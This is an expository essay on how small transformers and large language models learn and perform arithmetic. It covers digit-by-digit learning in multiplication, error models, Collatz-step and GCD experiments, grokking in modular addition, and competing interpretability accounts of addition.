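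Whether the long-range dependency has gone is partly a matter of definition. The highest bit of the product still depends on the lowest bits of the input, but the information now travels one cell at a time. Wei doesn't count this as long-range, and compares it to light taking eight minutes to reach Earth from the Sun. The practical lesson from both accounts is roughly that networks learn to multiply when training breaks the calculation into small steps.

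### Why learning starts at the ends

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, attribute the pattern to the number of input digits a model needs to predict each output digit. They further trained two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on multiplication of three- to five-digit numbers. Accuracy was above 95% for the first and last digits of the answer but fell to about 10% in the middle, which is no better than guessing.

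They measure a shortcut by keeping a few input digits, setting the rest to zero, multiplying, and counting how often the output digit in question is right. For 4,827 × 3,916, keeping only the 7 and the 6 gives 42, and keeping the final digits gets the last digit right on every such problem. Keeping only the 4 and the 3 gives 4,000 × 3,000 = 12,000,000, which has the right first digit but the wrong second. Keeping the first two digits of each number gives 4,800 × 3,900 = 18,720,000, which gets the second digit right too. No small set of digits works reliably for the thousands place.

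Deng and colleagues plotted the quality of the best shortcuts that use only a few digits, and it formed the same U shape as the models' accuracy. They conclude that models learn the simplest shortcuts first and use more digits only when training requires it. On this view, models learn increasingly complex shortcuts but never the multiplication algorithm itself.

The match is good evidence about which digits are hard, but weaker evidence about the order of learning, because the accuracy figures compare models trained on different amounts of data rather than checkpoints of one model. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* reports the order within individual runs. In the runs with spaces, the model learned the two outermost digits first, then the next pair inwards, and the two middle digits last. A checkpoint with a middling exact-match score had therefore learned some digits and was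 still failing on others.

The conclusion about algorithms is stronger than the evidence supports. A "shortcut" that uses every input digit and always gives the right product is multiplication, and this measure can't show how a network computes it. The successful network that Bai and colleagues reverse-engineered does combine the right pairs of digits.

Multiplying a long number by a single digit helps test whether the middle digits are learned last because they depend on more digit products, since here they need no more than their neighbours. In 345,901 × 8, each output digit depends on one digit product and a carry, and the one or two digits to the right usually determine the carry. If only the number of products mattered, we would not expect the middle digits to be learned last.

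Zhao and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The models still learned the answer's digits in order from the 41st down to the third, while also learning upwards from the units. This happened with the answer written in normal order, in reverse and in two shuffled orders, and again with 50-digit numbers.

*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) also finds that models learn the first and last digits fastest when multiplying by one digit. It points out that the last digit needs no carry and the first is only a carry. This explains why models learn the two ends first, but not why learning then spreads gradually inwards. Perhaps models can line up digits more easily near either end of a number.

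### Near misses from a sound method

A model that gets a middle digit wrong may still have the right method. In the models trained with spaces, the remaining errors were mostly in the two middle digits, and almost all were off by exactly one. Researchers found that one of these networks internally represents the carry into each column as an angle on a ring.

To test whether the network uses this angle, they took its internal state from a problem where the carry into the thousands column was 5 and inserted it into a problem where the carry was 10. In up to 84% of cases, the thousands digit changed to match a carry of 5. A small error in the angle would make the carry one too high or too low. In the running example, a carry of 10 instead of 11 gives 18,901,532, which has one wrong digit and is off by about 0.005%.

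Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, give a more general account of how small inaccuracies become wrong answers. They compare a real model with an imaginary one that never errs. Before writing a token, a model computes a vector, which is a list of numbers. In their simplified picture, it then writes the token closest to that vector. The real model's vector is slightly off because its attention always gives some weight to irrelevant tokens.

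Raju and Netrapalli make three assumptions about the largest such deviation in an answer:

- The answer is wrong if the length of the deviation exceeds a threshold τ.
- The deviation has q independent components, each with a normal distribution around zero.
- The variance of each component is σ²c², where c is the length of the task.

The chance a of a fully correct answer is then the chance that the squared components add up to less than τ²:

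$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\,\frac{q}{2rc^2}\right), \qquad r = \frac{q\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. The parameter r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the formula reduces to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. Accuracy is almost perfect while $rc^2$ is well below 1, then drops quickly as $rc^2$ increases.

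The variance grows with the square of the length because the same slightly wrong weights process every token, so the errors on different tokens tend to be in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, many would cancel out and the variance would grow only in proportion to the length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. For multiplication, the models had to multiply 7,869 by numbers of varying length, and the prompt spelled out the method. The best fit for Gemini 2.5 Pro was r = 0.0079 and q = 4.8. The table compares the formula at these values with a simpler rule in which every digit has the same independent chance of error. The simpler rule is set to match the formula at 10 digits.

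| Digits in the second number | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 10 | 72% | 72% |
| 20 | 10% | 52% |

Raju and Netrapalli report that the independent-error rule fits their data poorly. On their account, a model can be nearly perfect on short numbers and mostly wrong on long ones while following the same method throughout. Writing a token also removes any deviation too small to change it, so not every small inaccuracy adds to the error. Rounding every cell to a whole number after each step has a similar effect in Wei's automaton.

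The formula predicts only whether an answer is exactly right, not how close a wrong one is. One slip in a sound method can produce a near miss. For example, multiplying 4,827 by 900 should give 4,344,300. If a model writes 4,354,300 instead and does everything else correctly, its final answer is 18,912,532, which has one wrong digit out of eight.

The good fit doesn't establish the cause. The formula has two adjustable parameters, so it can match many curves that start near 100% and then fall. A version in which the variance grows in proportion to c, as it would if the errors were unrelated, fits just as well on average. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked after the prompt prescribed a method, which led Raju and Netrapalli to suspect that the model had been using different methods for different lengths.

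Raju and Netrapalli also tried to reduce the noise. A new prompt had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place and write out the sum of products for each column, such as the 71 in the example, before carrying. The fitted noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, and Flash outperformed Pro, which used the ordinary prompt. They credit the labels, which should help the model attend to the right digits. But the new prompt also replaced the addition of several long numbers with smaller steps, and that alone could have helped.

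The size of the steps clearly matters in small models. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model with about 10.6 million weights that learned to split 983 × 43 into products such as 900 × 40 = 36,000. It got the single-digit products and the zeros right, but then had to sum as many as nine terms in one step. Its exact-match score on multi-digit multiplication was 0%, even though its answers were structurally close to correct.

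In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) asked five small language models to calculate 16,991 products without writing out intermediate steps. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of its wrong digits were off by one, as a faulty carry would produce, but some wrong digits don't look like carry errors.

In the tens column, though, 93% of its wrong digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the right digit, against 44% expected by chance. An off-by-one error always changes parity, so these errors must have another source. The model may store a digit's parity separately from its exact value. The successful network in Bai and colleagues' study represents odd and even digits as two separate groups. But the effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma, so it isn't a general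 feature of multiplication errors.

### How current models do without tools

How long a number a language model can multiply without a calculator or code depends heavily on whether it can write out its working. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get more than 90% of three-digit products right without written reasoning, but the leading models could not do five-digit products this way when the paper appeared in July.

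*Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026) found that leading models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit numbers, smaller ones collapsed at four digits, and all failed at 15. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits strongly predicts accuracy. By this measure, 4,827 × 3,916 scores 64 and 4,000 × 3,000 scores 16. This makes sense because every zero removes a row or column of digit products.

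More recent models did better in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 (2025). The test has seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, each repeated five times. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. The sample is small, and the hardest multiplication uses such recognisable numbers that it may well appear in training data.

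The update calls this a major improvement on May 2025, when no model solved the hardest product. But the 2025 answer key for that product was slightly wrong because JavaScript had rounded it. An exact answer could have been marked wrong, and nobody has rerun the older models.

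## The long Collatz step: exact on some inputs, wrong by a rule on the rest

When small transformers learn addition or multiplication, they usually get some digits of each answer right before the whole answer. They learn the long Collatz step differently, as Charton and Narayanan (2025) describe in *Transformers know more than they can tell*. At any point in training, a model answers some kinds of input almost perfectly and almost always fails on the rest, and most of its wrong answers follow a simple rule.

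The task comes from the Collatz sequence. Start with any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, replace n with (3n + 1)/2. (A famous conjecture says that the sequence always reaches 1, but the experiments don't depend on it.) A long Collatz step starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. Starting from 7, this gives

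$$7 \to 11 \to 17 \to 26 \to 13$$

with three up-steps and one halving, so the answer for 7 is 13.

Each up-step multiplies n + 1 by 3/2, because (3n + 1)/2 + 1 = 3(n + 1)/2. In the example, n + 1 goes from 8 to 12, 18 and 27. With k up-steps and h halvings, the answer is therefore

$$\kappa(n) = \frac{(3/2)^k\,(n+1) - 1}{2^h}$$

For 7, this is (27 − 1)/2 = 13. Anyone who knows k and h can use this formula without running the loops, but k and h vary from one input to the next.

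### Loop lengths in the binary ending

Both lengths depend only on the last few binary digits of n. Each up-step removes one factor of 2 from n + 1, and the up-steps stop when none are left, so k is the number of 1s at the end of n in binary. For example, 7 is 111 in binary and has three up-steps.

The number of halvings is less obvious. Suppose n ends in 01, so that k = 1 and n = 4m + 1. The up-step gives 6m + 2 and the first halving gives 3m + 1. If m is even, 3m + 1 is odd and the step ends, so every number ending in 001 has one up-step and one halving. If m is odd, n ends in 101 and at least one more halving follows. The next binary digit determines whether the halving stops there, and so on.

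Charton and Narayanan prove that the last k + h + 1 binary digits determine both lengths. The last digit of an odd number is always 1, which leaves k + h digits that can be 0 or 1. A given pair of lengths therefore applies to one in $2^{k+h}$ odd numbers.

### The same accuracy levels in every base

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 small transformers, one for each number base from 2 to 57. Each model learned from about 300 million pairs of an odd number below a trillion and its answer, with no intermediate steps. They tested each model on 100,000 random numbers and counted only exact answers as correct.

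Accuracy was as low as 25% in base 3 and 37% in base 11, and as high as 99.7% in base 24. All but one of the even bases reached at least 88%, and all but one of the odd bases stayed below 83%. During training, accuracy in every base jumped between the same few levels: about 25%, 37%, 55%, 71%, 81% and some higher ones.

Models at the same level also succeeded on mostly the same inputs. The base-15 and base-17 models both scored about 81%, and on a shared test they were both right or both wrong 98% of the time.

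The accuracy levels match how often certain binary endings occur. The base-11 model got almost every number ending in 001 right and about 97% of those ending in 1011, but less than 1% of numbers with any other ending. Since all odd numbers end in 1, the ending 001 fixes two more digits and covers 1/4 of them, while 1011 fixes three more and covers 1/8. Together they cover 3/8 of odd numbers, or 37.5%.

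Charton and Narayanan explain the whole sequence of levels as learning one more binary digit at a time. When the digits a model can distinguish don't settle the loop lengths, the model uses the most common lengths for that ending:

| Binary digits distinguished | Lengths used for each ending (up-steps, halvings) | Odd numbers answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All odd numbers (1, 1) | 25% |
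| 2 | 01 (1, 1); 11 (2, 1) | 37.5% |
| 3 | 001 (1, 1); 101 (1, 2); 011 (2, 1); 111 (3, 1) | 56.25% |
| 4 | 001 (1, 1); 1101 (1, 2); 0101 (1, 3); 1011 (2, 1); 0011 (2, 2); 0111 (3, 1); 1111 (4, 1) | 71.9% |

The base mainly affects how quickly a model moves up these levels. In base 32, the last digit of a number gives its last five binary digits, while in base 3 a model has to use every digit just to tell odd from even. The level a model reaches in a given base can also vary. Charton and Narayanan report 70% for base 7 in their main results but 37% in a later comparison.

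It is still unclear how the odd-base models find the binary endings. When Charton and Narayanan trained models only to convert numbers between bases, accuracy stayed below 0.2% for every conversion from an odd base. This makes the Collatz results more surprising, although a full conversion requires up to 40 binary digits and a model at the 71% level needs only the last four.

### Wrong answers from the right formula

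The right answer is always odd, yet the base-27 model gave even answers a quarter of the time. Charton and Narayanan divided each wrong answer by the right one. In about three quarters of this model's errors, the ratio was exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two, which is what happens when the model halves too few times.

Take 213, which is 11010101 in binary. The full calculation has one up-step and six halvings:

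$$213 \to 320 \to 160 \to 80 \to 40 \to 20 \to 10 \to 5$$

The base-27 model had learned to make at most three halvings after a single up-step. For inputs that needed more, it almost always gave the result after three, which would be 40 for an input of 213.

That answer, 40, is eight times too large. It also shares no digits with the right answer, 5, which is a single digit in base 27, while 40 is a 1 followed by the digit for 13. It would score badly on a measure based on value or digits. Structurally it is close, because the up-step and the first three halvings are right and the only mistake is stopping too early.

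When Zhao and colleagues' models learned addition, their errors gradually narrowed around the true sum. With the long Collatz step, a model can keep giving the same wrong answer for one input while it learns to answer others correctly. By the rule in the table, a model would answer 160 for 213 at both the first and second levels, although its overall accuracy would have risen by half between them. The answer then halves at each further level until it reaches the correct value, 5. Each change brings the answer closer to 5, but only 5 itself counts as an exact match.

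Models also use too few up-steps. The number 31 needs five, which lead to 242, and one halving then gives 121. The base-19 model had learned at most three up-steps, and when an input needed more, it usually used three and then halved once. For 31, three up-steps lead to 107, and halving that gives 53.5. The model can only write a whole number near 53.5, which is less than half the right answer. Depending on the base, 80% to 95% of errors on inputs that need more up-steps than the model has learned fit this pattern.

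Most even-base models make the same mistakes in a less tidy form. All the answers in the training data are odd, so these models learn to end with an odd digit even when their calculation leads to an even number. Many of the base-26 model's wrong answers are a small odd number away from two, four or eight times the right one. Over a fifth of its wrong answers are also missing their last digit.

### Are the loops the only difficulty?

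Charton and Narayanan report that in over 90% of failures, the model does the right calculation with the wrong loop lengths. They conclude that "the limit is the loops, not the arithmetic". This conclusion fits the models at the middle levels well, but the best ones less well.

The base-24 model made 243 errors in 100,000 tests, and 84% of these were within 1% of the right answer. One up-step too few would have made the answer about a third too small, and one halving too few would have doubled it, so in most of these errors the model probably had the right lengths but made an arithmetic mistake. One wrong answer differed from the right one only in the sixth and seventh of its ten base-24 digits, an error of about one part in nine million.

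Models that learn multiplication also get the ends of the answer right and the middle wrong, possibly for the same reason. The base-24 model made most of its errors on inputs with eight or more up-steps. Nine up-steps mean multiplying n + 1 by 19,683 and dividing by 512, which is hard for a small transformer even when it gets the lengths right.

In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) studies a version of the task without the loops. The model makes a single move, to n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. With enough different training numbers, models in all six bases tested reached full accuracy. This supports the view that the loops cause much of the trouble. However, all six bases were even, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in the odd bases where models struggled most with the long step.

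Carrying makes even the single step difficult. In base 6, tripling a digit gives a multiple of 3, and adding an incoming carry of at most 2 is never enough to reach the next multiple of 6. The carry a digit passes on therefore doesn't depend on the carry it receives. In base 8, some digits pass on a larger carry if they receive one, so a change in the last digit can affect the first. The model needed about 400 training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6, but about 6,000 in base 8.

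Charton and Narayanan also tried the opposite experiment, in which models predicted only the two loop lengths and did no arithmetic. In bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, where the digits directly show the binary ending, the models scored 100%. In most other bases, they did worse than on the full task. The base-30 model got 56% of the lengths right, compared with 89% of the full answers, and the odd-base models never learned to answer anything but "one up-step, one halving".

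It seems strange that a model has more trouble learning to predict the lengths than learning to calculate an answer that depends on them. Charton and Narayanan suggest, but did not test, that this is because the constant answer gets too much partial credit. It gets both lengths right for 25% of inputs and at least one right for 75%, so small changes to the weights would bring little improvement. The full task has no such easy answer.

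### Greatest common divisors: different classes in each base

*Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023) had earlier found that transformers learn another task one class at a time. The models read two numbers up to a million and output the largest number that divides both, such as 4 for 8 and 12.

In base 10, the model learned a list of divisors that begins 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, and it output the largest number on the list that divides both inputs. When the greatest common divisor was 15, it output 5, and when it was 7, it output 1. These errors were again predictable, and the wrong answer always divided the right one.

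Unlike in the Collatz task, the classes depended on the base. The last digits of a decimal number show whether 2 or 5 divides it, but not whether 3 does. In base 2, the last digits show only whether powers of two divide it, so the base-2 model answered 1 instead of 15. For the long Collatz step, the binary ending matters whatever base the model uses.

The average score overstated how much some models had learned. Two random numbers have no common factor above 1 about 61% of the time, so always answering 1 scores 61%. The base-31 model had exactly that score and could correctly give only two of the 100 possible answers from 1 to 100. The base-30 model scored 94.7% but could correctly give only 27. Charton therefore also tested the models on data in which all 100 answers were equally common.

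The high Collatz scores hide a similar gap. The base-24 model was wrong on every test number with 11 or more up-steps, but only one in 1,024 odd numbers has that many. The same model would score below 60% on a test with equal numbers of inputs for each count from 1 to 16 up-steps.

Average accuracy can also drop sharply when a model has lost almost none of what it learned. Charton trained a base-10 model on data in which answers from 1 to 100 were equally common. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% between successive checkpoints, while the number of divisors it got right stayed at 14. The model couldn't distinguish pairs whose answer was 1 from pairs whose answer was 3, 7 or 9, so it gave them all the same answer. At the first checkpoint that answer was 1, which is right for most random pairs, but at the next it was usually 19 or 11.

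In larger bases, models sometimes learned new divisors suddenly after a long pause, much as in grokking. A base-1000 model made no visible progress for about 100 rounds of training, each with 300,000 examples. Its accuracy on pairs whose answer is 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% in five rounds. Soon it also handled multiples such as 6 and 15, because it had already learned the divisors 2 and 5.

Charton got the best results by making small inputs and large divisors more common in the training data, which raised the number of correct answers to as many as 91 out of 100. A similar change mostly hurt the Collatz models, which suggests that the rarity of examples with many up-steps was not what held them back. When Charton and Narayanan made all up-step counts from 1 to 16 equally common, accuracy in the odd bases fell to about zero. Most even bases also did slightly worse, although base 24 rose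 from 99.7% to 100%.

### An algorithm or a growing list of cases?

Charton and Narayanan conclude that their models do not learn a general algorithm. In *Mathematical Discovery*, a set of slides for a talk, Charton describes the result as "a series of special cases". On this view, the model sorts inputs into classes and then applies a separate function to each class.

The cases have a lot in common. Charton and Narayanan note that once a model recognises a new class, it answers that class almost perfectly at once, as if it already had the general formula and only needed the right lengths. But a model could also build each new case by slightly extending an old one, without having a formula that works for any length. The function for four halvings, for instance, is the function for three with one more halving.

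The predictable errors also don't show whether the model has a general formula or a separate function for each case. Either way, a model that can't distinguish inputs that need six halvings from inputs that need three will treat them alike.

The failures on long loops are better evidence for a list. About 290,000 of the base-24 model's training examples would have had 11 or more up-steps, yet it got no test inputs of this kind right, although it was nearly perfect on short loops. A model that had learned to repeat the up-step until the result was even should have done better. The 100% score after training on more long loops shows that such data can extend the list, but not that the model could handle loops longer than those it was trained on.

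In a similar test on the single-step task, Gomezjurado Gonzalez removed odd numbers with long carry chains from the training data. Accuracy on even numbers, which don't need these chains, stayed at 99.9%, but accuracy on odd numbers never rose above 38%. The model had not learned from short chains how to handle long ones.

Charton and Narayanan point out that ordinary software has limits too, since many programs handle only numbers of up to 64 bits. But a programmer can raise that limit without teaching the program each loop length separately. Even the base-24 model falls short of a learned algorithm, although it answers most inputs exactly.

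To show that the network runs an algorithm, researchers need to show that it uses the input's binary ending, not just that the ending can be recovered from its internal activity. Gomezjurado Gonzalez used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a network's internal activity, to recover the input's remainder after division by small powers of two. The probe worked just as well on a network with random weights, because in an even base the last input digits already contain this information. The same problem arises in studies of how trained language models add.

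## How trained language models add: rules of thumb or an algorithm

Researchers best understand how neural networks do arithmetic in the case of modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. Small transformers can learn a method for this task that works on every input. Large language models use parts of this method to add ordinary numbers, but researchers disagree about whether the models follow an algorithm or combine many rules of thumb.

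Adding hours on a clock is addition modulo 12. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 8 + 6 = 14, and 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. Turning the hour hand gives the same answer without any division. At 8 o'clock the hand points 240° clockwise from the top. Six hours turn it another 180°, for a total of 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock.

### Modular addition as rotation

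In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They found that the network turns each number into several angles, like a clock whose hands move at different speeds. If a hand makes $k$ full turns as the number goes from 0 to 113, its angle for the number $a$ is $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.

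The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. It adds two angles using standard identities from trigonometry. If α is the angle for a and β is the angle for b, these are

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta$$

It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

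A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1.

This network used five values of k, or frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 100 + 50, the correct remainder is 37. If all five frequencies have equal weight, 37 scores 5, its neighbour 38 scores about −2, and 53, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6. A small disturbance to this method therefore wouldn't tend to produce answers close in value to the correct one.

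One frequency would not be enough to identify the right answer. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 would have a cosine of 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. The other frequencies have similar near-ties, but with different wrong answers, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

Not every network learns this circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier studies in which small networks learned different circuits for the same task when the training settings changed.

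### Progress that accuracy doesn't show

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a typical case of grokking.

To find out what happened in between, the researchers used the finished network's five frequencies to define two measures for earlier checkpoints. *Restricted loss* is the error that remains when they remove everything except those frequencies from the network's output. It falls as the rotation method develops. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs when they remove only those frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on rotation for answers it had previously memorised.

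| Passes through the data | What the network does | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorises the training answers | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Builds the rotation method | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Sheds the memorised answers | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle period, the network keeps giving the same answers to the training pairs but changes how it produces them. The rotation method is in place well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. The jump comes when weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the weights, removes the remaining memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok.

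In modular addition, then, memorised answers come first, not near misses. When Zhao and colleagues' models learned ordinary addition, they got the leading digits right long before the whole sum, so their outputs visibly improved during training. In modular addition, a checkpoint from pass 9,000 may be close to a working adder internally, but its answers to new problems don't show this. The amount of data may partly explain the difference. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training pairs, the losses on training and unseen pairs fell together.

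A practical drawback of these hidden measures is that they depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Nanda and colleagues also point out that the measures can't predict when the jump will happen. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) tries to explain how the frequencies emerge from random starting weights. It proposes a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network happen to start out well placed and come to dominate during training.

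### Many neurons with narrow rules

Language models with billions of weights are much harder to analyze. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =". Each answer is a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer at once.

Activation patching identified the important parts of each model. This means running the model on one problem, replacing one component's activity with its activity on another problem, and measuring how the answer changes. In Llama 3 8B, much of the computation happened in the neurons of the middle and later layers, where a neuron is a single unit that combines its inputs into one number. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were enough to explain most of the model's behaviour on a given operation.

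Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active in subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number or two identical numbers. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each push the score of 158 up a little, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern, counting a match when more than 60% of the problems overlapped.

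The team then switched neurons off (ablation) to test whether the model depends on them. When they switched off all neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on problems that fit the heuristic fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%. It fell less on problems that didn't fit. In a second experiment, they switched off neurons from several heuristics that fit a given problem. This did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't fit.

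Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. On average, the problems it got wrong had more neurons whose heuristics matched the problem, but together those neurons promoted the right answer slightly less. If the errors came from missing heuristics, the model should instead fail on problems that few heuristics cover. The result looks more like a noisy method than a list of rules with missing entries, although it doesn't rule out a list of badly calibrated rules.

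The researchers also examined the public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons in this final set already accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. In grokking, by contrast, rotation replaces memorised answers.

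However, step 23,000 was the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, and the ablations used only problems that the model got right. The study therefore can't show whether Pythia went through a stage of near misses before step 23,000.

These rules largely apply however a problem is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tested three Llama models on problems written in symbols, text and code and found that neurons mostly kept the same heuristic role. Agreement was lower for division, perhaps because there are fewer possible whole-number answers.

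### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reach a very different conclusion about similar models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

In their account, a model's internal representation of a number a consists mainly of nine quantities. One is a itself, and the other eight are the cosine and sine of its angle on four circles:

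$$a,\quad \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\quad \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

T is the circle's period, the number of steps it takes to go round once. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. To add two numbers, the model would add their positions on every circle, as in modular addition:

| Period | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | What this shows about the sum |
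|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It ends in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is 95 or 195 |

The largest circle, with period 100, would almost determine the answer by itself if the model could read it precisely. But 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on that circle, so a little noise could make the model confuse them. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

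Representing numbers only as positions on a line would work badly for the same reason. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997), but adding positions on this line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum and replaced its representation of the first number with the helix for a different number. This raised the score of the new answer 86% as much as inserting the full representation did. Attention heads carry the helices for both numbers to the last position in the text, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They call this the "Clock" algorithm.

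The researchers could not isolate how the network makes the sum's helix from the helices of the two numbers being added, which is the addition itself. They suspect that it uses trigonometric identities, as Nanda and colleagues' small network does. The sum's helix also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models, and the researchers allow that the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses together.

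### A rough path and an exact path

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a third account, based on how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. One path through the network estimates the approximate size of the sum while another works out its last digit. Combining the two results gives the sum. If the first path narrows it to between 88 and 97, for instance, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

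Anthropic's researchers tested this by suppressing Claude's internal signal for a number ending in 6. Claude then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the signal for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the same logic would predict 92. The two paths seem to be partly separate, but the account doesn't predict every result.

When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but developed its own way of doing sums without written steps. An explanation that a model gives after answering is therefore weak evidence of the method it used. Steps that a model writes before answering can be part of the calculation, as they were in the model trained on the GASING method.

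### Do the accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues study individual neurons, Kantamneni and Tegmark study the representation that many neurons share, and Anthropic traces paths through the whole network. Their accounts could all describe the same mechanism.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the best evidence for this, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching them off reduced accuracy on sums of two numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86%.

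Each of these neurons responds to the sum in a repeating pattern, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The combined output of neurons with the same period indicates the sum's position in that cycle. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, an explanation from an interpretability company involved in the study, uses 6 + 8 as an example. The group with period 2 produces 0, while the groups with periods 5 and 10 each produce 4.

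The same neuron can therefore look like a heuristic or like part of an algorithm. One of the 28 neurons responds when an even number plus an odd number makes an odd sum. Nikankin and colleagues' method would probably classify it as a heuristic about remainders. Feucht and colleagues treat it as one of two neurons that produce the position on the circle with period 2. The neuron can't add numbers alone, but it can still be part of an algorithm, just as a single step is part of long addition.

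Feucht and colleagues also offer some evidence about the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. The trigonometric identities require multiplying a quantity from one number by a quantity from the other. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B multiply two internal signals, and in questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one signal from each number. In ordinary addition, however, each signal already combined information from both numbers. GPT-J's neurons don't multiply signals in this way, so the model would need to add by some other means.

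Anthropic's two paths fit this picture fairly well. Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 determine the last digit, while the larger circles and the line give the approximate size. But circles may not explain everything, since a neuron that responds only to answers between 150 and 180 doesn't repeat every 100 numbers. Feucht and colleagues think they may have missed some neurons with longer periods, because keeping only the 28 neurons they found reduced accuracy mainly on sums of two large numbers.

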